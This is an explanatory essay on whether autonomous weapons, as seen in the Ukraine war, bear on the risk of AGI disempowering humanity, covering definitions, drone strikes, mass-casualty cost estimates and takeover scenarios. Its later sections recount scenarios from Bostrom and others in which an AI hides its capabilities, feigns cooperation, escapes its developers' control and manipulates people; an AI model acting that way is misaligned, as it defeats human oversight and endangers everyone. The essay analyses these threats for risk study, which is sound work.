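# Autonomous weapons and the risk that AGI disempowers humanity

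## What are autonomous weapons, and what would it mean for AI to disempower humanity?

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Navies and air-defence units have operated simple versions for decades, and investigators in Ukraine now recover small AI-guided ones from the wreckage of Russian attacks. A different worry is that far more capable AI systems might one day take control of humanity's future away from humans. Some people who study that danger regard autonomous weapons as part of it. Others answer that an AI able to disempower humanity would not need armed drones, and that the weapons are a separate, earlier problem of arms control. Much of the disagreement depends on how each side defines its terms.

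### A weapon defined by what it does

States have never agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. Perrin de Brichambaut (2025) quotes the most widely used one, from the United States Department of Defense, in an article for Finabel, a European body for cooperation between armies. It describes a weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". This includes any weapon that functions this way, even without AI, and excludes even very sophisticated weapons that don't. According to the Turkish broadcaster Anews, the operator of such a weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where.

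*Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on the subject, counts some old machines as autonomous weapons, including sentry guns that fire at anything moving inside a set area, the US Navy's Phalanx system and Israel's Iron Dome. Iron Dome detects objects by radar and determines from their direction and speed whether to fire at them. People can supervise all of these systems, but they cannot watch and react nearly as fast as the machines can.

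Military writers usually sort weapons by how much control a human has over them. With a person "in the loop", the weapon does nothing until that person acts. With a person "on the loop", the machine handles part of the job and the person can step in. A weapon with the human "out of the loop" selects and attacks targets by itself. The last two categories differ by degree, since a commander who can switch off a sentry gun has some control over it, though not over any particular shot.

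Several related technologies fall outside the definition. A remotely operated drone has a pilot who watches its video and chooses what to hit. AI that recommends targets leaves the decision to a person, at least formally. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports that under current US practice, AI may detect, identify or rank targets while a human makes the final decision, and it puts the AI-assisted targeting of the Iran War in this category. Cyberweapons are also excluded, because they attack through software and carry no physical armament. This matters for the wider dispute because an AI system that did its damage through computer networks would not be using autonomous weapons.

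For questions of catastrophe, the most useful way to classify autonomous weapons is by target. *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (2020), by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, divides them into three groups this way. Aguirre worries most about lethal weapons that target people, which FLI has campaigned to prohibit. He worries less about weapons that target crewed vehicles and military installations, because these targets are more likely to be legitimate and any mass damage would fall on an army. He adds that if such weapons work well, armies may soon replace the crewed targets with uncrewed ones. The risk from weapons that target other autonomous weapons varies. Aguirre knows of nobody who wants to ban automated defences on ships, but a very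 effective shield against ballistic missiles could upset the balance of nuclear deterrence.

The same drone could move from one of Aguirre's classes to another with a change of software, because developers train the recognition software on thousands of images of a category. IBTimes Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians, Marking Ominous Shift* (2026) gives "military truck" and "person" as typical examples. A strike in the summer of 2026 also showed that the intended target does not determine who dies.

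### What armies have used so far

Most of the public evidence comes from the war in Ukraine, where AI is most often used to finish an attack that a human has begun. VTC News, in *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu*, described one such attack with a Ukrainian drone called Bumblebee. The crew found a warehouse that Russian drone operators were using, locked the drone's camera onto the building's wall and flipped a switch. Near the ground the drone lost all contact with its pilots, but it kept the wall in view and flew into it. By spring 2025, Bumblebee drones had made more than 1,000 combat flights, according to the manufacturer's documents.

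This limited autonomy spread because it works. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* summarises interviews with dozens of Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. They reported that automatic guidance over the last stretch of flight raised the hit rate of small piloted drones from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, mainly because the drone no longer needed a stable radio link or a very skilled pilot. One such guidance module costs $50 to $100. Even so, the 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that Ukraine bought in 2024 were only about 0.5 per cent of that year's production.

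None of this meets the definition, because a person still picks the target. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* concluded that fielded systems typically did not carry out the whole sequence of finding, selecting and engaging a target. Its data date from 2024, however, and three later disclosures describe greater autonomy.

In June 2026 *New Scientist* reported that Ukraine had tested fully autonomous drones near Chasiv Yar around the middle of 2024. According to Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, ten quadcopters in "Terminator mode" flew to a set area, searched it with onboard AI and attacked whatever they found, with no link to any operator. According to Channel 24's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*, the team learned the result by sending ordinary piloted drones afterwards,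 which found a couple of dead soldiers and a truck. Nobody has published footage of the attack, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. In *Lethal algorithms*, the weapons scholar Amy McAuliffe notes reports that the drones were pre-programmed, which would leave it unclear whether they really chose their targets. If the test happened as Kokhanovskyy describes, it is the clearest case so far of autonomous weapons killing people in this war, but he is the only source for it.

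McAuliffe dates the arrival of the Russian V2U drone to early 2025, and says that Ukrainian analysts found a computer made by the US chip company Nvidia inside recovered examples, running decision-making software. Variants from late 2025 had no external communications hardware. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* points out that outsiders do not know which targets the developers trained the drone to engage, and that an operator could also remotely steer the version described in the article onto a target.

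The fullest evidence concerns a strike on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. A small Russian Molniya drone crashed into a wall near a gas station and killed a 19-year-old student and two men, as Andrew E. Kramer reported in *The New York Times* that August. Meduza's *NYT: A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer killed 3 civilians* (2026) gives the reasons Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators call it autonomous. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Molniya drones from the attacks on the city carried a camera and an Nvidia minicomputer but no antenna. The computer was unencrypted, so the experts could view its stored terrain images and read the code, which they say showed what kinds of target the software would recognise. They think an operator programmed the drone to fly to that gas station,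 and that near the station the software picked out an object to hit, probably the propane tanks. The drone did not reach them because, according to The Insider, it failed to get round a nearby building.

Sources disagree about whether this was an autonomous weapon. Meduza's headline calls it fully autonomous, while McAuliffe speaks of partial autonomy. Newsbeast's *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας* cites Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher, who says that Russian technology of this kind is not fully autonomous at every stage of an operation. The accounts describe much the same sequence of events but differ over what to count as the target. A human chose the gas station and the software chose to strike a propane tank there, so the software selected the target only if the target was the tank. On that reading the weapon fits the definition, but it is a borderline case, far from a machine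 that roams a region looking for enemies.

The evidence has limits too. A missing antenna shows that nobody was steering, but not that software selected the target. A missile can also fly to a fixed point by comparing the ground below with stored pictures, as American Tomahawk cruise missiles did in the 1980s. The claim that software selected the target rests on the code, and the people who read the code work for one side in the war. Reporters from *The New York Times* did photograph the Nvidia modules in two other wrecked drones, but their article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians.

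Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said that Ukrainian forces are also testing drones in Russian-annexed Crimea that select their own targets. Meduza found no reported deaths from those tests. Russia's use of such drones may be growing. Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian presidential adviser on defence technology, says that the Zaporizhzhia sector sees dozens of Molniya drones with autonomous control every day, according to UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets*, though this is only one official's count. As of late 2026, both armies are trying out weapons that select targets, Russia has probably killed civilians with one, and human pilots still direct most of the drones and cause most of the casualties.

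Outsiders will struggle to do better than this. A drone that operates autonomously, without a data link, may leave no operator logs or video, as Small Wars Journal observes. From the outside, a drone whose software selects targets can look the same as one whose software only follows a pilot's choice. Governments also have reasons to slant their accounts. Ukrainian rules require a person to verify the target before the final approach, which gives Kyiv a motive to deny any exceptions. Ukrainian officials also have an interest in publicising Russian strikes made without such verification. The two armies also define human control differently. McAuliffe writes that Russia considers it enough for a person to be able to set a weapon's parameters or deactivate it.

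### Why none of this requires general intelligence

The software in these drones is narrow AI, which performs one kind of task. It holds its course by comparing the camera picture with stored images of the terrain, looks for shapes that match a category it was trained to recognize, and steers toward a match. The Ukrainian military analyst Oleksii Hetman, in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, stresses that such a system does not "understand" the situation as an operator does. The software runs on a computer that Nvidia sells to students and start-ups for a few hundred dollars. Driverless cars rely on very similar computer vision, as *Warfare* notes, so companies that improve consumer products also improve the military technology.

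How much a machine may do without permission is separate from how much it is able to do. The sentry gun has complete freedom to fire but almost no intelligence, while an AI that could run a company might not be allowed to send an email. Aguirre sees one link between the two, which is that a weapon may need only simple software to kill effectively but might need something close to general intelligence to reliably obey the laws of war, because the judgements are so hard. Armies can evidently deploy weapons that kill effectively before they have ones that reliably obey those laws.

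### What disempowerment would mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. The fear is that it could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. By this definition, even a war that kills hundreds of millions of people is not an existential catastrophe if the survivors can rebuild.

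Human disempowerment is the lasting loss of humanity's ability to steer its own future, whether or not anyone dies. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) distinguishes three conditions that people often conflate. Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people and can make them act as they otherwise would not. Incapacitation is the loss of the means to build a decent life, such as food, shelter and social ties. Disenfranchisement is the loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation, and it is closest to what most writers on AI risk mean by disempowerment. A disenfranchised humanity might still live comfortably, but it would have no say in what happens next.

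AI could disempower humanity without seizing power and without anyone intending it. Governments and companies could hand one decision after another to AI systems until the world became too complex for anyone to follow or redirect.

An AI takeover is disempowerment by AI systems that seek power for themselves. For example, systems that already run much of the economy and the armed forces might use that position to gather wealth, develop new technology and shut people out of government. Bales explains that some researchers expect AI to seek power because money, technology and influence help with almost any goal, so a capable system that pursues a goal may pursue them too. He guesses that AI will not seek power without limit. He also finds that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, and that the case for AI becoming that powerful is still speculative.

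In a power grab, a person or small group uses AI to seize illegitimate control. For example, a president who loses an election might stay in office by having armed machines clear the streets instead of police officers, who could refuse. Everyone outside the group loses power, but some humans still hold it. Autonomous weapons are obviously useful for a power grab, but much less obviously useful to an AGI acting for itself. Arguments that conflate the two cases tend to go wrong.

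### How the dispute arose

Aguirre published his essay in November 2020 on two online forums about existential risk. He and his colleagues had the strong impression that parts of the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, doubted that autonomous weapons mattered much. His essay began the debate by responding to this view, though he admitted that he had never seen the argument for it made in detail or in writing.

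He gave three reasons to care. Some anti-personnel weapons would be weapons of mass destruction, since one person could kill a great many people with little support, and he estimated a cost of only a few hundred dollars per death. Autonomous weapons would also make war more likely to start and to escalate, including nuclear war, as machines on both sides reacted to each other too fast for anyone to intervene. And rules for these weapons would be a rehearsal for the governance of AGI, because rival states would have to restrain themselves over a military technology that each of them wants. (States have discussed such rules for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, or CCW, where they decide by consensus, and have agreed on nothing binding.)

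None of the three reasons depends on an AGI using autonomous weapons to take over the world, so Aguirre's case can hold even if sceptics are right that an AGI would not need them. Asking whether these weapons are part of AGI risk involves three questions.

Autonomous weapons might cause an existential catastrophe directly, by killing so many people that humanity never recovers. They might also be a risk factor, making a catastrophe more likely without directly causing it. For example, a weapon that raised the chance of nuclear war would be a risk factor even if it never hit anyone.

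The sceptics' strongest argument is that an AGI might not need autonomous weapons. It might gain control without open violence, meaning force that its victims can recognise as an attack while they could still resist it. In that case, the counterfactual share of autonomous weapons, the part of the risk that would disappear if they did not exist and all else stayed the same, would be small. The share might be larger for a power grab, because its leader has to find people or machines that will use force.

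Work on autonomous weapons could reduce AGI risk even if no AGI ever controls a drone, provided that diplomats and engineers learn lessons that also apply to AGI. However dangerous the weapons are, the work might not reduce AGI risk if those lessons do not transfer or if the same people would achieve more by working on AGI directly.

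## Could autonomous weapons alone cause an existential catastrophe?

Even if nobody ever builds AGI, people could use autonomous weapons to cause an existential catastrophe in two ways. They could kill everyone, or so many people that the survivors never recovered. They could also hold everyone under a rule that nobody could ever end. Most of the debate has been about killing, because Aguirre estimated what it would cost.

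### Why a small drone might be a weapon of mass destruction

Aguirre counts a weapon as a weapon of mass destruction if one person could kill a great many people with it. Guns and tanks don't qualify, because killing ten times as many people with them takes roughly ten times as many soldiers. A small drone that finds a person and kills them with a bullet or an explosive charge could qualify, because whoever releases one could as easily release thousands. Campaigners call such drones "slaughterbots", after a short film FLI released in 2017.

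Most people use "weapon of mass destruction" for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which tend to kill indiscriminately. Aguirre doesn't think a weapon has to be indiscriminate to count, because we would almost certainly still use the term for a germ engineered to attack only people with certain genes. He thinks the ability to discriminate makes drones more likely to be used. An attacker could target a uniform, an ethnic group or a list of faces, which would ease some of the moral qualms that stop people from mass killing, and could then occupy a city whose buildings were still standing. The Future of Life Institute's *10 reasons why autonomous weapons must be stopped* warns of ethnic cleansing and genocide on the same grounds.

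Aguirre's drone consists of a tiny aircraft, a bullet and the parts of a smartphone. He thought mass production could plausibly bring its price down to $100 with near-future technology. If half of the drones succeed, each death takes two drones, or $200, which he doubles to cover delivery. At $400 a death, killing 100,000 people would cost $40 million. A single nuclear warhead costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, and a state must first spend billions to develop it.

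He also suggested that the drones for such an attack might fit in one 40-foot shipping container. This is only just possible, because the attack needs 200,000 drones and each would have about a third of a litre of space. At 100 grams each, they would weigh 20 tonnes, which a container can carry.

### The price of killing eight billion people

At $400 a death, killing all eight billion people would cost $3.2 trillion, about 11 per cent more than the $2.887 trillion the world's governments spent on their armed forces in 2025 (SIPRI, 2026). It would also be more than three times the $954 billion spent by the United States, the biggest military spender.

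Drones could get cheaper, however. Alexey Turchin's paper *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* used 2018 prices and assumed that a superpower would pay at most $100 billion for a weapon of this kind. Small camera drones then sold for $30. Turchin thought $10 was achievable without exotic manufacturing, and $1 was possible if computer hardware kept getting cheaper. But a drone that can fly several kilometres may cost several hundred dollars. The table applies Aguirre's other two assumptions, a 50% success rate and a doubling of the cost to cover delivery, to a range of prices.

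| Price of one drone | Cost per death | Cost for eight billion deaths | Share of world military spending in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $2,000 | $16 trillion | 554% |
| $100 | $400 | $3.2 trillion | 111% |
| $30 | $120 | $960 billion | 33% |
| $10 | $40 | $320 billion | 11% |
| $1 | $4 | $32 billion | 1% |

A great power could pay the sums in the lower rows over several years, so money alone would not rule out the attack. But the calculation leaves out how much harder it would be to kill the last people on Earth than the first.

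Suppose that an attacker sends two drones at every person at once, and that each drone has an even chance of success. Both drones would fail against a quarter of the world's eight billion people, leaving two billion alive. To kill everyone with an average of two drones each, the attacker would have to learn which attacks had failed, find the survivors and try again. If each round killed half of those still alive, about a million people would be left after 13 rounds and nearly 4,000 after 21. In practice, later rounds would kill a much smaller share than the first, because the survivors would be the hardest people to find.

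### Getting the drones to the people

The short range of small drones is another obstacle. Turchin estimated that small electric drones could fly for about ten minutes, enough to travel one or two kilometres, so a container of them would threaten only people nearby. A circle with a radius of two kilometres covers about 12.6 square kilometres. In a city with 10,000 people per square kilometre, slightly less dense than New York, about 126,000 people would be inside it. To kill 100,000, the drones would have to kill about four in five of them, including people indoors.

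Attackers could use more containers, but weight would then become a problem. Turchin calculated that a billion drones of 100 grams would weigh 100,000 tonnes and that only large cargo ships could deliver them. Sixteen billion would weigh 1.6 million tonnes, and someone would still have to carry them inland to every village. He suggested that small combustion engines might extend a drone's range to about 1,000 kilometres. Solar cells might let a drone recharge itself and travel perhaps 10 kilometres a day, taking years to cross a continent. He expected that solar drones could not cross oceans, which would give people on very remote islands a chance of survival.

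Much smaller machines would avoid some of these problems. In a footnote, Aguirre imagines a suitcase holding ten million gnat-sized drones, each carrying poison. Turchin cites an older estimate that 50 billion microdrones carrying enough botulinum toxin to kill humanity would fit in a suitcase, although at the weight he gives, 200 micrograms each, they would weigh ten tonnes. The main difficulty is making such small drones work. When Turchin wrote, the RoboBee, an experimental flying robot weighing 0.08 grams, could not carry a useful battery or computer. A drone has to carry its own power, sensors, computer and weapon, and a gnat-sized one that could find people across a city would be a different technology from any drone that armies now fly.

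### Bogosian's objections and Aguirre's replies

Kyle Bogosian had argued in an earlier forum post that effective altruists should not campaign for a ban on these weapons. In 2020, in comments under Aguirre's essay, he doubted that a swarm could kill so many people. He wrote that $100 drones had a range of only about 100 metres, while consumer models that could fly one to eight kilometres cost several hundred or several thousand dollars. A slaughterbot would also have to carry a weapon and a computer, which would shorten its range.

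He then worked through an attack from a single container. At 20 kilometres an hour, the drones would need half an hour to reach people 10 kilometres away. If they attacked immediately, the explosions would warn people nearby, who would alert others by phone. If they waited until they had spread out, people would notice them overhead. Few people are outdoors at any moment, even at rush hour, and those inside could wait until the batteries ran out, probably within minutes. Several launch points would shorten the flights but make the timing and logistics much harder.

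Bogosian also expected people to adapt. If swarms became a serious threat, cities could put light coverings over pavements and install launchers for defensive drones. He thought that building hundreds of thousands of killer drones would take more industrial capacity than any non-state group could acquire. He also doubted the scenario because nobody seemed to be developing such drones publicly three years after FLI's film.

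Aguirre replied that the film was meant as a warning about the future, and that the absence of a nuclear war does not show that there is no risk of one. As evidence that companies were developing relevant weapons, he cited a report by PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, that discussed Turkey's Kargu drones. He called Bogosian's scenario highly speculative because it assumed that attackers would make little technical progress and that governments could protect every soft target. He added that even if the defences worked, they would be very expensive and people would live in fear. Bogosian answered that several of his constraints needed no preparation, and that anyone who assumes attackers will improve should assume the same of defenders.

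Aguirre agreed with Bogosian that smaller states were far more likely than terrorists to carry out an attack that killed a thousand or more people. He worried that manufacturers would sell the weapons widely and that some would then leak to other groups. Bogosian's points about range, warning and shelter also apply to smaller states, but his point about industry does not, since a state can build factories.

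### What the war in Ukraine has shown

Bogosian's observation that nobody was developing such drones is out of date, since both armies in Ukraine are now testing drones that select targets. The hit rate of drones with automatic guidance makes Aguirre's 50 per cent look reasonable for the last stretch of flight. That rate is weaker evidence about the whole attack, because a soldier had already found the target and flown the drone close to it. The reported Ukrainian test of 2024, in which drones searched for targets themselves, produced no confirmed hit rate.

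The price of $100 still looks too low. In Ukraine a guidance module alone can cost that much, and the weapon also needs an aircraft, a battery and an explosive.

Ukraine showed in June 2025 that drones can be smuggled close to a target. Its security service hid small drones in trucks, had the trucks driven deep into Russia and attacked bombers at several air bases. According to President Volodymyr Zelensky, the service used 117 drones, each with its own operator, and took about a year and a half to prepare. The operation supports Aguirre's view on delivery and Bogosian's on logistics. It did not meet Aguirre's definition of a weapon of mass destruction, because using more drones required more operators.

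Defences have had mixed results. Jamming stops many piloted drones, but not those that fly without a radio link. Physical barriers still work, and both armies have hung nets over supply roads, much like Bogosian's covered pavements. Both also use interceptor drones. In Zaporizhzhia, a building stopped the Russian drone from reaching its probable target, but the attack still killed civilians who had no warning.

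Nobody has tried a surprise attack on an unprepared city with 100,000 autonomous drones, so its effects can't be known from the war. The war has made such a weapon easier to imagine than it was in 2020. But the drones used in the war have depended on a large supply system of factories, vehicles and crews, even when the last minute of flight was automatic.

### Could swarms kill a million people?

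In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) defined a global catastrophe as an event, or a connected series of events, that kills at least a million people across several regions of the world within a few years. This threshold is well short of extinction. They concluded that drone swarms were unlikely to cause such a catastrophe in the near future unless political, economic or technological conditions changed.

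Maas and colleagues argued that terrorists would struggle to prepare such an attack undetected or carry it out worldwide. States could do more, but many already have weapons that kill as many people for a similar price or less. An American B61 nuclear bomb costs an estimated $4.9 million, and a Minuteman III missile with three warheads costs $48.5 million. They judged that swarms might be somewhat less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, though a state without access to uranium or plutonium might find swarms easier to obtain.

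The third reason was supply. In 2019 the defence publisher Janes expected buyers worldwide to purchase 2,000 attack drones and more than 80,000 surveillance drones over the following decade. People bought about five million consumer drones in 2020. Maas and colleagues acknowledged that a million-death attack could become feasible if all of that commercial production went into weapons, but they thought the small military market showed how hard it would be to get enough armed drones.

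That last argument is weaker now. The CSIS figures imply that Ukraine made roughly two million drones in 2024. Most were much smaller and cheaper than the military aircraft that Janes tracks, but a swarm needs small, cheap drones. At Aguirre's success rate, two million drones would kill a million people. However, almost all of Ukraine's drones needed a pilot, and nobody has shown that so many could reach unprotected people. At its 2024 production rate, Ukraine would need about 8,000 years to build the 16 billion drones in the calculation for all of humanity.

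Maas and colleagues allowed for exceptions. They thought more study was needed on drones carrying chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and on the use of autonomous weapons for genocide or repression within a country. They also considered attacks on targets whose destruction would cause widespread damage, such as nuclear power stations or narrow shipping canals. However, an attacker could hit many of those targets without autonomous weapons, and it was unclear whether such attacks would kill a million people.

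### How hard it is to kill everyone

In May 2025, the American think tank RAND published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They then tried to disprove it by considering scenarios involving nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the climate.

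Nuclear weapons would probably not kill everyone, even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world. There are too few to hit everyone directly or contaminate all usable farmland, and the team expected some people to survive the nuclear winter. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. A combination of diseases might kill nearly everyone it reached, but something else would have to kill the communities that isolated themselves. A few hundred million tonnes of extremely powerful greenhouse gases, less than the weight of plastic people make in a year, could heat the Earth until no part of it was fit for humans.

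RAND did not test autonomous weapons as a separate way to kill everyone. *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), The Sociable's account of the report, describes drones being used to spray a virus on people. But the study's standard applies to any weapon. A swarm that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity, far more than in Aguirre's example, would leave as many survivors as the disease.

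The study also identified four things an AI would need to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding the plan, and the ability to keep going without humans. Human attackers with drones could meet the first three. The fourth is harder for them because the people who repair the drones would also have to die, and the drones would have to keep killing any remaining people without repairs. Turchin thought that a serious threat would require drones able to operate alone for days to years, and he noted that their moving parts are fragile.

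Every drone has to be built in a factory, whereas a pathogen copies itself inside its victims. This is one reason someone who wanted to kill everyone would probably choose another weapon. Turchin estimated that biological weapons might cost thousands of times less than drones. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* ranks AI-enhanced bioweapons and cyberattacks as near-term dangers and autonomous drones as an intermediate one. Aguirre expected autonomous weapons to raise the risk of global catastrophe mainly through escalation to nuclear war, at least in the medium term, unless they could replicate themselves.

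Drones might matter more in combination with other weapons. In RAND's disease scenario, isolated survivors would have to be hunted down, and drones are better suited to that than to killing eight billion people. At $400 a death, killing 800,000 survivors would cost $320 million, although finding them in the remotest places would cost far more than the drones. Turchin describes a similar combination in a world war, with nuclear weapons hitting cities and bunkers, diseases reaching remote populations, and drones attacking scattered or lightly protected people. He concludes that drone swarms alone are unlikely to become an existential risk but could contribute to the collapse of civilisation in such a war.

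Turchin thinks that drone swarms could become a global catastrophic risk only if AGI arrived late compared with progress in narrow AI and manufacturing, drones cost less than a dollar, defences lagged behind, and armies built swarms as strategic weapons for killing civilians. The last condition may be the most important, because it would put a very large stock of the weapons in place before anyone decided to use them on everyone. He points out that a standing robot army makes it much simpler to order the killing of all humans, since the machines have already been built and distributed. No country is known to have a stock close to that size.

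### Control takes far fewer deaths than extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that studies and publicises these dangers, objected that RAND had set the wrong test. In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, it argued that those who seize power seldom kill all their subjects. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in every 8,000 of the country's inhabitants. The Observatory added that once a conqueror is in control, it can kill everyone else by any means it likes.

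The Observatory is right that control and extinction are very different goals, and its argument suggests that drones would be much better at achieving control. The same $40 million that pays for 100,000 deaths in Aguirre's calculation might frighten many millions of people into obedience. But the Dutch example is weaker evidence than the ratio implies, because Germany bombed Rotterdam several days into an invasion with a much larger army, which then had to occupy the country. A surrender is an existential catastrophe only if the victims can never recover their freedom, and the Dutch recovered theirs when Germany lost the war in 1945.

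Autonomous weapons could help a ruler stay in control for longer by replacing soldiers and police who might disobey. But without AGI, the weapons could not choose to rule by themselves. Permanent subjugation would require a person or group to command them, keep them supplied and defeat every rival who might free the population, including rivals with their own drones. The regime would also need a way to transfer power when its first ruler died.

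Of the dangers autonomous weapons pose, mass killing is the one best supported by evidence about the weapons themselves. A state with a wartime drone industry might kill hundreds of thousands of people, and the weapons' ability to select victims could make genocide easier. Neither would be an existential catastrophe if the rest of humanity could recover.

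## Could an AGI take power without open violence?

People who consider autonomous weapons irrelevant to the risk of an AGI taking power argue that an AGI, unlike a dictator, wouldn't need soldiers or machines to replace them. It could earn money, recruit helpers and invent technology that nobody else had, while behaving as its developers hoped. Humans would notice the danger only after they had lost the power to stop it. An AGI that could do this would have little use for drones, and one that couldn't would probably lose a war against existing human armies, so getting rid of drones would hardly change the risk.

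In *Domination*, the lawyer and programmer Matthew Butterick calls robot armies economically irrational, because an AI would have simpler and cheaper ways to do the same thing. He thinks people imagine them because of films like *The Terminator*, whose makers choose what is exciting to watch. But he is writing about humanoid robots, and his argument is weaker for drones that cost a few hundred dollars and that armies already buy by the thousand.

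### Three meanings of "without open violence"

People who say that an AGI could win without open violence may mean that it would hide its aims until resistance was useless. On this reading, violence counts as open only while the victims can still resist, so the AGI could be extremely violent afterward. For example, an AGI that deceived everyone for ten years and then killed them in an afternoon would have won without open violence.

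They may instead mean that the AI would kill with something like a pathogen rather than an army. People might know they were dying of a disease without knowing that anyone had attacked them.

Taking power without open violence may also mean gaining control without killing anybody. An AGI might come to own most of the economy, or persuade governments to let it make their decisions.

The claims that an AI could hide its aims, kill everyone with a pathogen, or take control peacefully need separate evidence, even though one AI could do both of the first two. An AI that kills everyone has to keep power stations running without human workers, whereas one that takes control peacefully can go on paying them. Autonomous weapons have no part in a plague or a bloodless takeover, but an AI that had hidden its aims might well use them when it finally moved to take power.

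### Bostrom's four phases

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the best-known account of a hidden takeover. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds humans at nearly every kind of thinking, so the term implies more ability than "AGI" does. Bostrom divides a superintelligence's rise to power into four phases.

In the first phase, researchers build an AI that can improve itself with their help. In the second, it becomes better at designing AI than they are, and each improvement makes the next one easier, so its abilities grow very quickly. In the third, it prepares covertly by making a long-term plan, hiding how capable it has become and pretending to cooperate. If its developers have cut it off from the internet, it persuades someone to connect it or finds a flaw in their security. It can then earn money, buy computing power and affect the physical world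 through hired services, automated laboratories or people who agree to help.

The last phase, overt implementation, begins when the AI is strong enough not to need secrecy. The AI might start by killing all humans and destroying any automatic systems that could oppose it. In Bostrom's example, the AI has already spread microscopic factories across the planet, and at a set time they all begin to produce nerve gas or "target-seeking mosquito-like robots".

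Those robots would be autonomous weapons, so the best-known story of a takeover without a fair fight involves autonomous weapons. But the story gives little support to people who want to ban the ones armies are developing now, because its AI invents its own weapons and makes them in secret. Bostrom also says the AI could probably find better ways to kill. He considers an AI that hacks into weapons built by humans, but he thinks this might be needlessly slow for a system that could build its own machines.

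The AI also would not need to kill people deliberately. If it were sure that humans could not interfere, it might ignore them and cover the Earth with solar panels, reactors and computing centres until people had nowhere left to live.

Whether an AI could take power this way depends on how far ahead it gets in the second phase. Bostrom lists six abilities that would help it take over: improving its own intelligence, planning, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and making money. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to his chapter, explains that he calls one of these a superpower only if the AI's ability substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. An AI that can hack better than any human doesn't have the hacking superpower if the world's security engineers, with their own AI tools, can together keep it out.

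The guide also quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a similar gain in power. Bostrom points out that a fairly small increase in brain size made humans the dominant species. Davis replies that the much larger increase before humans had no such effect. He asks whether a superintelligence might be to humans as an elephant is to mice, which it does not rule despite its far bigger brain.

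Participants in the discussion also argued that humans 20,000 years ago had roughly our brains but very little of our power, so most of the difference must come from knowledge that people have accumulated and passed on. This counts against the idea that raw intelligence is enough to gain power. The argument is less reassuring about AI, because developers train their models on a large part of that knowledge.

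### Killing without an army

Bostrom also describes a superintelligence that designs a deadly microbe and gets people to make it, some of whom don't know what they are helping with. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) accepts that this story is consistent but calls worrying about it today misguided. The paper argues that people have concentrated on the mind behind a catastrophe and neglected the means of causing one. No superintelligence controls the world's nuclear weapons, and ordinary humans started every past war with words. Malicious people helped by "machine savants", AI systems that are brilliant at one job, might do much of what people fear from a superintelligence. The paper assumes that these people could also use machine savants to build killer robots.

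The paper's view of what was worth worrying about "today" is out of date because AI has advanced a great deal since 2021, but its main point still holds. A weapon that people can use without AGI is dangerous before AGI arrives. This is true of pathogens as well as drones, and it gives governments a reason to control both, whatever they think about AGI takeover.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how the US government might detect and respond to AI threats, describes another scenario, in which AI agents research new weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and gather resources and influence. They attack only when they are confident of overpowering humanity. They might also work on robotics and chip manufacturing, because after the attack they would need to rebuild the infrastructure that people used to run. The study calls this particular scenario quite unlikely and suggests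 that AIs this capable could probably think of more sophisticated plans, such as provoking a war between great powers.

The most detailed recent version is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for many years. In their story, a company trains an AI called Sable, which develops goals that its makers never intended. It escapes the company's control, gets money, and pays or manipulates people to work for it. Later it releases an engineered disease that gives many people cancer. The survivors are short of workers and desperate for treatments, so they give AI more computing power and robots. Eventually Sable no longer needs any humans.

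In the story, Sable does not have to defeat people in battle with armed robots. The disease is useful to it because the slow disaster leaves people alive to run the power stations and gives them a reason to build the machines that will replace them.

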